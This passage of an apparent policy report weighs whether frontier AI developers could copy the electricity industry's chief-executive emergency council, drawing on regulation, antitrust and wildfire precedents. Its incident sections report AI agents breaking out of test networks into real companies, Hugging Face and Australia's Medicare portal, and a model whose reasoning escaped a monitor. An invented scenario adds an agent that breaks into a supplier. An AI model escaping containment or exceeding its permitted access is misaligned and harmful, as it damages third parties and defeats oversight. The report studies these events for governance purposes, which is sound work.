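| Secure AI Act | Compulsory NSA access at least 21 days before release | No |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Compulsory evaluation by CAISI | No, and the company could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline |
| Anthropic's June framework | Testing modeled on aviation safety | Yes, and it could reverse a release |
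| Amodei's November plan | Risk assessments, outside audits, evaluators inside companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next | Yes, and it could block training |

The FRONTIER Act would instead rely on private inspectors, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess the largest developers at least every six months. Developers above a lower size threshold would have to publish a safety plan, pay for a yearly audit and normally send the department a quarterly summary of the risks from models they use internally. Breaking the reporting rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day.

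David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture," meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The criticism has some merit, and Khan makes a related point about OpenAI's blueprint, under which audits and evaluations could burden any startup trying to reach the frontier. But Amodei's plan would also let officials stop Anthropic's own training runs, which is an odd request from a company that only wants protection from competitors. Leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for strict limits on the same day, so if the objection applies to Amodei, it applies to most of the industry's leaders.

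### Who has proposed a council of chief executives?

None of these proposals appears to include one. Designation comes closest, because a new sector would probably get a coordinating council. But such a council need not include chief executives, and electricity's early council did not. The recommendations in *The Invisible Backbone* do not mention chief executives. The FRONTIER Act would make each large developer give the Commerce Department three contacts. One of them would answer the department's inquiries, a role that a compliance manager could fill.

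Leading AI companies have also suggested a self-regulatory body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves under federal supervision. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has reportedly discussed the idea with the industry, according to King & Spalding. Such a body would resemble NERC more than the ESCC, because it would oversee safety standards. The electricity sector has both kinds of organization, so a self-regulatory body for AI would neither rule out nor replace a council of chief executives.

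No author seems to have named the ESCC as the model for an AI council. The AI and electricity industries are both represented in the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, whose members include Google, Microsoft, Amazon and one of the ESCC's co-chairs, but the alliance does not appear to have announced any plan for an emergency that starts with an AI model.

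## Which conditions of the council's success do frontier AI developers share?

A handful of executives control the most capable AI models, which gives frontier developers one clear advantage over utilities. The developers lack several other conditions that helped the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council, including separate markets, a reliable way to recover costs and a long habit of helping one another. The biggest difference is that an AI emergency may start in a member's own product, and the remedy may be to switch that product off.

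### What makes executives take part

In March 2015, the National Infrastructure Advisory Council (NIAC) named five elements of a successful partnership: senior executives take part themselves, they trust one another, industry and government both benefit, the process is simple, and someone runs it. In its answers to the National Security Council that December, NIAC also said executives should stick to national priorities that need their level of authority, produce measurable results, have experienced staff, and agree on tasks jointly with government.

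According to NIAC, chief executives work with the government when a problem could hurt their finances or operations and they cannot solve it alone. Some also hope to prevent regulation they consider unnecessary. Antitrust law and conflicting economic interests can keep them from taking part.

These lists are about keeping executives involved, but the electricity industry's history suggests other conditions too. Hurricanes give the council frequent practice, and crews from one utility can work on another's lines. Regulators usually let utilities recover storm costs. The government also has compulsory standards and orders to fall back on.

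AI developers could hire staff and agree on a simple process within months. The other conditions depend more on the industry itself.

### Who would be on the call

The electricity industry needs three trade associations and 27 council seats to represent its thousands of utilities, whereas the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could confer on one call. Each of them could probably get a model withdrawn worldwide the same day, while a utility's chief executive can commit only a small part of the grid.

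The National Infrastructure Advisory Council found that large global companies often delegate decisions to the heads of business lines, so officials would have to work out whether they needed Google's chief executive or DeepMind's. Chinese developers would presumably not join an American coordinating council. No chief executive can recall a model once the public has downloaded its weights.

Utilities also know to call the Department of Energy, which runs laboratories that study the grid and does not set utilities' rates. NIAC thought executives would stay skeptical unless a secretary or deputy secretary kept attending.

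AI developers have plenty of access to senior officials, and the government has experts at the Commerce Department's testing center and the National Security Agency. But several agencies share authority, and none clearly leads in an emergency. The Commerce Department's roles may also conflict, because it tests models and it issued the order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline. In NIAC's chemical industry case study, companies were reluctant to share information with the Department of Homeland Security because it regulated them. A developer with a worrying test result might hesitate to share it with the Commerce Department for the same reason.

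### Competition, payment and borrowed staff

A utility doesn't lose customers by lending crews to a neighbor, because each utility usually has a monopoly over the wires in its territory. AI developers, however, compete for the same customers and the same small pool of researchers. While Fable 5 was offline, its users could turn to OpenAI or Google.

Rivals do cooperate when an outsider threatens all of them. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to detect Chinese competitors that were copying their models' abilities, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The largest communications companies also had a well-established way of working with the government on national security, despite competition that one chief executive described to NIAC as "cut throat."

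The chemical industry went further after a gas release from a plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Chief executives created Responsible Care, a safety program that companies must join to belong to the industry's main US association. Each chief executive signs the program's code, and an independent auditor must certify the company every three years. Companies with no part in the accident joined too, presumably because the accident had damaged confidence in all of them. Responsible Care is a good precedent for a common safety code among rival AI developers, but it is weaker evidence for an emergency council, because NIAC found that chemical executives almost never dealt with the federal government as a group.

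Paying for help should be fairly easy, since developers could reimburse each other for a few engineers' time, as utilities do. The larger cost is sales lost while a model is offline, which no regulator would let a developer recover from customers. Puerto Rico's utility delayed asking for crews after Hurricane Maria partly because it was unsure it could pay them. A developer facing a much larger loss might similarly delay a shutdown.

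Borrowed staff would also be less useful than line crews, because AI developers keep the details of their models secret and a visiting engineer could take valuable ideas back to a rival. Cyber Mutual Assistance is a closer comparison, because its helpers mostly give advice under a confidentiality agreement. Developers could advise each other the same way after a break-in at one company. If the problem is a flaw in a model, rivals could help by testing whether their own models have it, which would not require access to anyone's secrets.

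### Practice and compulsion

Utilities had been helping one another for decades before the council existed, while the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement dates from 2025. AI developers have emergencies to learn from, including the break-ins by their models in 2026, but there is little public sign that they managed those incidents together.

Frontier AI developers could realistically follow the example of the council's response to Heartbleed, a flaw that researchers found in widely used encryption software in 2014. Chief executives met to share information, and NIAC reported that utilities across the industry then acted quickly. A new way around several models' safeguards would be a similar problem, because it would affect many companies and none would have to admit to causing it.

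Utilities are also subject to mandatory reliability standards and can receive grid security emergency orders. The government can compel AI developers too, as the Fable 5 order showed, and the threat of more orders could push executives toward a council. But the criteria for that order are secret, and a developer that cannot predict what officials will do with bad news has a reason to withhold it. AI developers also have no federal standard to assure them that competitors are bearing similar safety costs.

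### What antitrust law allows

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, without weighing their benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason," weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Sharing the results of a safety test would probably fall under the rule of reason. An agreement to delay new models looks more like a limit on output.

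Utilities have less to worry about in a storm, because their cooperation brings electricity back sooner.

Existing law leaves room for joint safety work. An April 2026 comment from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University cited the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Under the act, partners in joint research who notify the government owe reduced damages if they lose an antitrust case. The comment also cited guidelines on collaboration among competitors that federal agencies issued in 2000 and have since withdrawn. An article in Lawfare proposed reinstating and updating such guidance to make clear that the rule of reason covers good-faith safety research.

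Developers have wanted clarity about how far the law lets them cooperate for some time. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes their fear that working together will attract regulators, and quotes Anthropic's request for guidance on what the law permits. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, June 2026) warns that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility.

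In September 2026, after leaders of the biggest developers publicly endorsed a slower pace of AI development, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They alleged an illegal agreement that could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, 2026). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Sam Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. The suit may fail, since executives can hold the same opinion without making an agreement, but any lawyer preparing a chief executive for an emergency call would probably mention it.

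AI companies have also asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a "ruse" and describes how to hold safety talks without an exemption.

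Others were more open to change. The Justice Department's antitrust chief said in April that he would consider "creative solutions" as long as his team could still take action against unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law was enough or the agencies should issue clearer guidance.

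An emergency council would need much less than the exemption the companies requested. A developer can withdraw its own model without anyone's agreement, and its rivals can hear the warning and decide separately about theirs. Antitrust lawyers sat in on all the discussions that produced Responsible Care, and they could also join an AI council's calls. The legal risk rises if the executives agree that all of them will hold products back, and a government order to each company would then probably be safer than a deal among them. Joining ANCHOR-CI would not solve the antitrust problem, because it is exempt only from the law on open meetings.

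### When a member causes the emergency

After a hurricane, the utility, its customers and the government all want power restored. An official told NIAC that chief executives and the government had "the same goal, to get and keep the power on." Customers may blame a utility for a slow recovery but not for the storm itself, and a chief executive who asks for help early looks like a responsible leader.

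Some AI emergencies would be similar. If a foreign government stole a model's weights, the developer would be the victim, and its rivals would want to know how the thieves got in.

The incentives change if the developer's own model is the danger, for example because it has escaped its controls. A chief executive who reports this to the council may be giving evidence to future plaintiffs and bad news to investors. The company holds most of the evidence and has a reason to interpret it in its own favor. It may also be honestly unsure, or disagree with officials about the facts, as Anthropic did over Fable 5.

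A utility can start selling electricity again once it restores power, but a developer that shuts down a model in response to a crisis would stop its own sales. NIAC noted that chief executives have duties to their companies' owners, so the developer's executive on the call would have to weigh a certain loss for those owners against an uncertain danger to the public.

The other members could gain customers from a shutdown, so the affected company might distrust their advice. They could also be too lenient, because their own models might soon have the same problem. Utilities mostly avoid having to judge one another because mutual assistance starts with a request from the company in trouble. However, this arrangement also let Puerto Rico's utility delay the help it needed.

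There is still a reasonable case that AI executives would cooperate. A disaster at one developer would probably bring strict rules for all of them, so the others have a reason to press that developer to act. Developers have disclosed some incidents voluntarily. Some may also want help stopping. In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed a letter asking for US support for tools to pace development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network then told Fortune (2026) that the companies wanted the option to slow down later, with a third party's support. A chief executive who expects to lose ground by stopping alone might welcome a way for everyone to stop.

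That argument is strongest when several developers share a danger. If only one has the problem, only that company pays for the remedy. Bhopal is an imperfect precedent because the chemical industry acted after the deaths and wrote rules for the future. Its Responsible Care program did not depend on persuading a competitor to close a profitable plant while experts debated whether it was dangerous.

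### Utilities start fires too

Utilities also cause disasters. High winds can blow trees into power lines or knock the lines together, and the sparks can start a fire. The Congressional Research Service's *Vegetation Management for Wildfire Mitigation Along Electric Power Line Rights-of-Way* (2026) links electrical ignitions to the Camp Fire of 2018, the Marshall Fire of 2021 and the Lahaina Fire of 2023. Together they killed more than 185 people and cost more than $24 billion. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Wildfire Risk Mitigation Best Practices* describes wildfire as a risk "both from and to the utility."

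The council has a wildfire working group led by chief executives, but this does not necessarily solve the problem of a member that causes harm. The group does useful work on prevention. According to the ESCC, it has worked with the Forest Service and the Bureau of Land Management on faster ways for utilities to maintain their lines on federal land. The American Public Power Association's *Wildfire Mitigation and Response* (2026) says that approval to remove one dangerous tree can take months or even years.

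Members also learn from one another's mistakes. Randy Howard, a co-chair of the group, told a federal conference in October 2025 that utilities had been "sharing near misses," the American Public Power Association reported. This is encouraging for AI because utilities share these incidents even though doing so means admitting that their own equipment almost caused harm. Howard said the group was urging every utility to consider developing a wildfire plan. He also thought it prudent for utilities to have a program for shutting off power in dangerous conditions, because one is hard to improvise in an emergency.

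A preventive shutoff is the closest thing in the electricity industry to withdrawing an AI model, because in both cases a company turns off its own product to protect the public. But each utility decides for its own lines, dangerous winds usually pass within days, and customers cannot switch to another utility during the shutoff.

The group has also discussed its members' liability. CISA lists nine meetings between the group and government from February 2022 to February 2024. CIPAC's *Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council Wildfire Working Group Agenda* (2023) includes "Strict Liability" for that June, and strict liability was the only specific topic on the CIPAC agenda for December. Under strict liability, a company can owe damages even if it was not careless. The Bureau of Land Management's *Annual Updates to Rights-of-Way and Land Use Authorization Cost Recovery Fee Schedule* applies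 it to foreseeable hazards from power lines on the bureau's land, up to a limit. The limit for 2026 is $3,413,000, according to the bureau's *Calendar Year 2026* (2026). The public power association wants Congress to have the agencies lower their limits, and supports a federal fund to help utilities after catastrophic fires.

Other meetings covered subjects such as the outlook for the fire season (CIPAC agenda, December 2022) and Forest Service permits (CIPAC agenda, February 2024). None of these four agendas mentions an investigation of a particular fire, but they are only a few lines long, so members may have discussed one anyway.

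The Eaton Fire near Los Angeles is a good test of what the council does when a member is under suspicion. The fire started on January 7, 2025, killed 19 people, and destroyed or damaged more than 9,000 homes and businesses. Five days after it started, the council held a call to make sure California's electricity providers had the resources they needed. The council's statement, which the American Public Power Association published, covers safety, restoration and rebuilding but not what started the fires.

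Southern California Edison was slow to accept that its equipment was probably responsible:

- **January 2025.** Edison said its data showed no anomalies on a line in the area until more than an hour after the fire began, according to KQED's *No Evidence Southern California Edison Equipment Sparked Eaton Fire, Utility Says*.
- **February 2025.** It still maintained that there was no evidence against its equipment, reported Fortune (2025).
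- **October 2025.** Pedro Pizarro, chief executive of its parent company, said investigators would "likely" find a link, according to ABC7's *SoCal Edison equipment 'likely' to be cause of Eaton Fire, CEO says* (2025).
- **July 2026.** The parent company said its equipment likely "was" associated with the fire, instead of "could have been," as Insurance Journal's *Edison Says Its Equipment Likely Associated With 2025 LA Fire* (2026) reported.

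Days later, the Los Angeles County Fire Department announced in *County of Los Angeles Fire Department Releases the Investigative Reports* (2026) that investigators had concluded that electrical arcing on an out-of-service Edison tower caused the fire.

Edison may have been genuinely unsure at first, because the tower was idle, but it also had strong legal reasons to be careful. More than 32,000 plaintiffs are suing it, according to Insurance Journal's *Edison Equipment Blamed for Deadly Eaton Fire in Los Angeles* (2026). The Justice Department sued it for negligence in September 2025, and Pizarro was on the council's roster the following April. One part of the federal government was therefore seeking damages from a company whose leader was working with another part to coordinate emergency response.

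Other institutions could settle what caused the fire, so the council did not have to. California requires utilities to report such incidents, fire investigators examined the evidence, and courts can decide who owes what. NERC requires owners of major high-voltage lines to keep trees at a minimum distance. Much of the money for claims is also arranged in advance. Customer-funded insurance covers the first $1 billion in claims against Edison, and Edison can then draw on a state wildfire fund. AI developers have some new reporting rules, but no equivalent of the fire investigators or the fund.

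The wildfire comparison only partly answers the objection. A council of chief executives can keep working after its members cause disasters, and it can help them prevent more. But no public evidence shows that the electricity council has persuaded a member to admit fault or stop a dangerous activity while the facts were in dispute.

The table compares the two industries on each condition, ending with the one that matters most.

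| Condition | Electricity | Frontier AI developers | Do AI developers share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives who can commit their companies | Thousands of utilities, 27 council members | Three clear leaders and a few others | Yes, more fully than utilities |
| A government counterpart with authority and expertise | The Energy Department leads | Several agencies, with no clear lead | Partly |
| Staff and a simple process | The trade associations provide them | The Frontier Model Forum could be a start | Not yet, but easy to create |
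| Little direct competition | Mostly separate territories | Same customers and researchers | No |
| Payment | Regulators usually allow recovery of storm costs | Nobody covers lost sales | Only for lending staff |
| Interchangeable help | Line crews and trucks | Warnings and tests, but secret models | Partly |
| A habit of mutual aid | Decades | Information sharing since 2025 | Barely |
| Frequent emergencies | Regular storms | Several incidents in 2026, with little visible joint response | Partly |
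| Binding rules and orders | Mandatory standards and defined emergency powers | Some reporting rules and unpredictable federal orders | Partly |
| Low antitrust risk | Yes, in a storm | Yes for most warnings, no for a joint pause | Partly |
| A common goal | Restore power | Stop thieves and attackers, but not always shut down a member's model | Only against outside threats |

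## What could a council of AI chief executives do, and how would it have to differ?

A council of AI chief executives would be most useful for decisions that only chief executives can make, such as withdrawing a product worldwide or telling a foreign government that a model has broken into its systems. It would have prevented few of the known AI incidents of 2026, because the companies often took weeks or months to notice them. Compared with the electricity council, it would need more people who can start a call, staff who can act before the executives join, and a government able to compel a member that refuses to act.

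### One testing firm, four developers

In the first half of 2026, models from several developers broke into real companies' systems during security tests. In each test, a model had to break into a practice network to find hidden information. The network was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but someone had left a connection open by mistake. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all used the same outside testing firm, Irregular.

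A separate incident brought these break-ins to light. OpenAI's models escaped from one of its own tests by exploiting an unknown flaw in another company's software. They then broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21. Most of the other dates below come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026).

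| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of an Anthropic model breaks into outside systems |
| April | The earliest of Anthropic's three other incidents |
| May | Google's Gemini breaks into three companies' systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent broke into its systems |
| July 21 | OpenAI says the agent was its own |
| July 23 | Anthropic starts searching its records and stops its security tests |
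| July 27 | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the organizations affected |
| Late July | Irregular informs the other developers |
| July 30 | Anthropic discloses three incidents |
| August 5 | Meta discloses one |
| September 9 | Anthropic discloses the January incident |
| September 18 | Google confirms its three |

Anthropic did not discover the January incident until August, and the two victims of the April and May break-ins that it managed to reach had not noticed anything either. A council would therefore have had no warning to pass on in January, though a warning then might have led Irregular's other clients to check their connections before the later break-ins.

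Once OpenAI spoke up, the news spread quickly. Anthropic found three incidents within a day of starting its search, and Irregular had told the other developers by the end of July, a few days after hearing from Anthropic. A council could hardly have spread the news much faster. It might have saved a few days in mid-July, since Hugging Face could have asked every developer at once whether the agent was theirs.

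Telling the public was the slow part. Google learned of its incidents at the end of July but felt they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). By then Anthropic had published an account of the same fault, so Google did not lack information. A voluntary council would have left Google free to stay silent, although the other chief executives might have pressed it to speak.

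None of the break-ins reported from Irregular's tests seems to have happened during those seven weeks, so an earlier announcement by Google would probably not have prevented any of them. But lawmakers and other testing firms would have learned sooner that four companies had the same problem. In an August letter about Meta's incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose.

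### Ninety-two days in Australia

On June 19, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the Australian government it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or personal information.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. It took 92 days for the news to reach the prime minister's office, in three stages:

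| Stage | Days | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | Up to 54 | Better monitoring of OpenAI's own agents |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the agency | At least 29 | A legal duty to report by a deadline |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 | A direct line to senior officials |

Neither a council nor a reporting law would have helped much with the first stage, because OpenAI apparently did not yet know about the breach. Its security team found it while reviewing billions of past training and test runs.

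A reporting duty would have made the most difference in the second stage. OpenAI may have needed some of that month to check what the agent had done, but a rule like the 72-hour deadline in the proposed FRONTIER Act would have forced it to send at least a preliminary notice. A standing channel between executives and officials would have helped only if OpenAI had chosen to use it. Sam Altman was not hard to reach. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese directly expressed his disappointment to Altman about the late disclosure.

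The third stage is the strongest argument for an executive channel. OpenAI sent its email at 2:42 in the morning to an address for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed it for almost 36 hours. Staff then spent several days confirming the flaw. A call from a senior OpenAI executive to a senior Australian official would probably have cut nine days to one or two.

The wording of a reporting duty would matter too. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July 2026, would require reports of only a few kinds of event, such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control. It would also exclude anything that happens during "structured testing," according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. That exclusion would leave out the Irregular incidents and the Hugging Face hack. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reported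 that the Medicare breach happened during training, so lawyers could argue about whether the exclusion applied. Even if it did not, the damage may have been too small to require a report. A duty under American law would also send reports to the US government, so Australia would depend on officials there to pass them on.

### Who should be on the call

The core members should be the chief executives who can stop a widely used model, namely those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies. Each would need a deputy with the authority to act when the chief executive is asleep or on a plane.

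Cloud companies should probably have seats on the council. They run the computers that many models depend on, so they could cut off a model when its developer has lost control of it. They would also have to lead the response to some emergencies, such as attacks on data centers, which an AI developer can do little about. CyberScoop reported that Iranian drones had attacked Amazon data centers. However, Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop models. If one of them disconnected a rival's model on its own initiative, it would look like it was taking advantage of the situation. The council could therefore agree that cloud companies would disconnect a rival's model only at the developer's request or on a government order.

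Chip companies have less to contribute in the first few hours because they generally cannot switch off chips they have already sold. They could join as advisors, as the ESCC's charter allows grid operators and fuel suppliers to do. Testing firms would be more useful advisors. In late July, the testing firm Irregular was in a better position than any single developer to see that the incidents were connected.

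The council should include companies that publish their models' weights. They cannot recall the weights, but they know how their models behave and can help victims recognize them. Sites that host downloads, such as Hugging Face, can remove the copies they control.

The hardest choice is whether to include foreign developers. The ESCC includes Canadians because the two countries share a grid, and AI models cross borders even more easily than electricity does. But American officials would not discuss classified intelligence with a Chinese company on the call. A practical alternative is to keep an emergency contact for each foreign developer and for government testing bodies abroad. Britain's AI Security Institute would be an obvious one to include, since it reported its own incident with an Anthropic model in August.

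### The government's side

The Commerce Department has the most relevant expertise, but developers might hesitate to report bad news to the agency that took Fable 5 offline. CISA knows less about frontier models but cannot shut one down, so developers might speak to it more openly.

CISA could run the calls, with the testing center advising and a named White House official settling disagreements between agencies. The Commerce Department would still hear bad news early, so it would need to publish the criteria for any shutdown order. Agencies could take a long time to accept the arrangement.

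### What should start a call?

The ESCC's co-chairs decide when an event is serious enough to bring members together. That works for hurricanes, which everyone can see. In an AI council, a co-chair might run the company with the problem, so any member, the lead agency or an outside victim should be able to start a call.

The council would also need a threshold for meeting, or it would meet too often. By September 26, OpenAI alone had notified more than 100 organizations of "misaligned agent activity," according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Technical staff could exchange notices about most cases. Executives would join only if a model was still out of control, someone might have stolen a model's weights, the same fault could affect several developers, or the victim was a government or an essential service.

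By that test, the Hugging Face incident would have led to a call because OpenAI's models had deliberately escaped and other developers could have the same weakness. The Irregular incidents would have qualified because they had a common cause, and the Medicare incident would have qualified because of who the victim was. Most of OpenAI's other notices probably would not have qualified.

### Actions to agree in advance

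An AI version of the ESCC Playbook should list actions that a duty officer can take without waiting for the chief executive. Developers have already tried several of them:

- **Pausing a service or a test.** Anthropic stopped all its security tests on the day it began its search, before it knew how many incidents there were. It later paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. A commercial product is harder to pause because customers may depend on it, so each company should decide beforehand which earlier version it would return to.
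- **Revoking access.** After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved, and stopped its researchers from using it.
- **Warning customers and victims.** A developer may not know whom to call. Three days after Anthropic began notifying the organizations affected, it still had not reached one of them. A shared list of emergency contacts would help, especially for governments and hospitals.
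- **Preserving records.** Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs and missed the January incident. It eventually searched about 481 million records. A developer that deletes its logs after a month could not do this, so the council would have to agree on how long to keep them and how to protect any customer data they contain.

The same document should include rules for testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the practices the company now requires of outside firms that test its unreleased models without the usual safeguards. A firm must check that the practice network is sealed before each test, tell the model what it may and may not touch, and monitor it continuously. If the developers adopted one set of rules, a firm like Irregular would not have to follow four different sets. The developers would need antitrust advice before agreeing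 on shared rules.

### What to tell the public

AI companies should copy the electricity council's "unity of message" only in part, because the first explanation of an AI incident is often wrong.

On July 30, for example, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It also listed differences from OpenAI's incidents, most of them favorable to itself. Six weeks later, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed. It now thought the models had dismissed evidence that their targets were real, and that one had behaved recklessly even when researchers made that evidence clearer. A joint statement in July would probably have blamed the open internet connection and left out the models' behavior.

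A joint message should therefore cover only what happened, who is affected and what they should do now. Each company could give its own account of the cause later. Victims should also have a say in the timing. In the Australian emails, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

### Practice

An AI council could start with simple drills, such as calling every member at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and timing how long each takes to find someone who can withdraw a model. Unlike GridEx, these drills would produce numbers that outsiders could compare from year to year.

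Larger exercises should include the companies that use AI. Michele Guido of the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure asked Utility Dive, "Who's making key decisions on that bad day?" Her group's earlier exercises showed that plans for a hurricane in one region were not much use when several emergencies happened at once. Withdrawing a popular AI model could create a similar situation by disrupting banks, hospitals and utilities at the same time.

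The executives also need a way to talk if their normal systems fail. The ESCC has a working group on emergency communications, set up with the Department of Energy and the industry's research institute. AI developers face the additional risk that an agent that has broken out inside a company might be able to read the company's email, so the council should have phones and a conference service that do not depend on any member's network.

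### Borrowing people and computers

Much of Cyber Mutual Assistance would work for AI companies, including the senior coordinators, the confidentiality agreement signed in advance, and advice from other companies' security staff after a break-in.

Lending evaluators, the specialists who test how models behave, is harder because they would need to see the details that developers most want to hide from each other. Independent groups are a better choice. OpenAI and Anthropic both turned to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic gave it wide access to records and permission to question employees. But Anthropic was still discussing the arrangement with METR on July 30 and did not announce a signed agreement until September 9. Developers could sign such contracts before an emergency. They would also need more than one group, because METR cannot investigate five companies at once.

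Lending computing capacity would be useful for some jobs. Anthropic used its own model to review 9.2 million records in its wider search, and a smaller company might not have enough computing capacity to do the same. But few developers would put their model weights on a competitor's machines. Access to other companies' models can also help victims. Hugging Face investigated its break-in with its own open-source models, and OpenAI later gave it access to models with stronger security skills.

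An AI council should differ from the utility program in two ways. It should not wait for a developer in trouble to ask for help, because the developer might not admit the problem. It should also be less secretive, and at least publish how many times it met and how many incidents members reported.

### A hypothetical emergency

The following emergency and the three developers in it, Alder, Birch and Cedar, are invented. Their council has a shared emergency line and a duty officer at each company. All times are on a Saturday.

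- **5:40 a.m.** A medical supply company in Ohio finds an AI agent changing orders in its warehouse system. The security manager cannot tell whose agent it is, so she calls the council's emergency line.
- **6:00 a.m.** Duty officers at every member company search their records. Alder's finds a match. A clinic had asked Alder's agent to get hold of scarce supplies, and the agent broke into the supplier to move the clinic up the list.
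- **6:20 a.m.** The officer blocks the agent and saves its records. She then finds eleven similar cases, all since an update on Friday, and sends a notice to the other developers.
- **7:15 a.m.** Birch finds two cases of its own. All three developers had bought the same set of training tasks. Cedar used it for a model whose weights it published in March.
- **8:00 a.m.** The chief executives join a call with CISA and the Commerce Department's testing center. An antitrust lawyer listens in. Alder's chief executive decides to withdraw the update. CISA asks for an hour's warning for thirty hospitals that use the agent to order drugs.
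- **8:30 a.m.** Birch's chief executive refuses to suspend its agent. She points out that it has caused two known problems in several million sessions, and offers to monitor it more closely.
- **9:30 a.m.** Alder returns to the previous version. The hospitals have switched to ordering by phone.
- **10:00 a.m.** CISA and the companies publish a short statement telling businesses what to look for.
- **Noon.** Hosting sites remove Cedar's model, which people have already downloaded 40,000 times.
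- **4:00 p.m.** Birch's agent breaks into a county's payroll system.
- **7:00 p.m.** The government orders Birch to suspend the agent, and it does so within the hour.

Most of the useful work happens before breakfast, through the emergency line and the duty officers. The chief executives' call matters for withdrawing Alder's update, which a duty officer would hesitate to do alone, and for protecting the hospitals. Beyond those steps, voluntary cooperation is not enough.

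### A member that refuses

Birch's chief executive could have been right. Two cases among millions of sessions might be a coincidence, and her company would bear the whole cost of stopping. The other members could spend the morning testing Birch's model and give the results to the government, which would improve on the Fable 5 dispute, but they could not make Birch stop.

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Secretary of Homeland Security that power. It would also require large developers to be technically able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models. That requirement may be more valuable than the power itself, because an order is useless if the company does not know how to carry it out without cutting off a hospital.

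### Weights that are already public

No order could recall the 40,000 copies of Cedar's model. The council could still help by publishing signs that the model is at work and by warning the organizations it is most likely to affect. Developers could also let victims use their models to find and repair the damage. This work is closer to ordinary cyber defense than to a recall, and people outside the council would do much of it.

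### Harm that is faster than a phone call

In one of the Irregular tests, an Anthropic model uploaded a harmful program to a public software library. The library's automatic defenses removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. A conference call could not have helped, even if somebody had noticed the program immediately.

Only automatic controls are fast enough for this. Anthropic has since built one that blocks a suspicious action during a test, ends the task and alerts a person. Such controls can also fail. A different monitor that Anthropic tried, which reviews a model's reasoning afterward, would have missed this incident because the model's reasoning led it to classify the target as simulated. A council could help companies compare which controls work, but it would have to do so before an emergency.

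### Three rival designs

The main alternatives are a voluntary council, a council backed by compulsory powers, and a technical incident center without chief executives, similar to the E-ISAC.

| Problem | Voluntary council | Council with compulsory powers | Technical center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins that nobody notices | Little help | Some help, if the law requires monitoring | The best chance, if developers share records |
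| A delay like Medicare's | Could save about a week | Could save about a month, with a reporting duty | Could save about a week |
| A member that will not stop | Persuasion | An order | No help |
| Biggest risk | Members stay silent or use meetings to lobby | Members hide bad news, or officials misuse the power | Warnings do not reach anyone who can withdraw a product |

A voluntary council is the easiest to start because the companies could set one up without waiting for Congress. Officials might also learn whom to trust before a serious emergency. But the council would depend on companies' willingness to report themselves. Google's silence in August and OpenAI's slow email to Australia are reasons to doubt that voluntary reporting would be enough.

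Officials with compulsory powers can compel a member that refuses to act and set a deadline for one that delays. But these powers also give a chief executive a reason to delay reporting a problem, perhaps by asking for another week of tests. Limits like those on grid security emergency orders would help, as would protection for companies that report early. Officials could still use the powers for political reasons, and they could be wrong in a dispute like the one over Fable 5.

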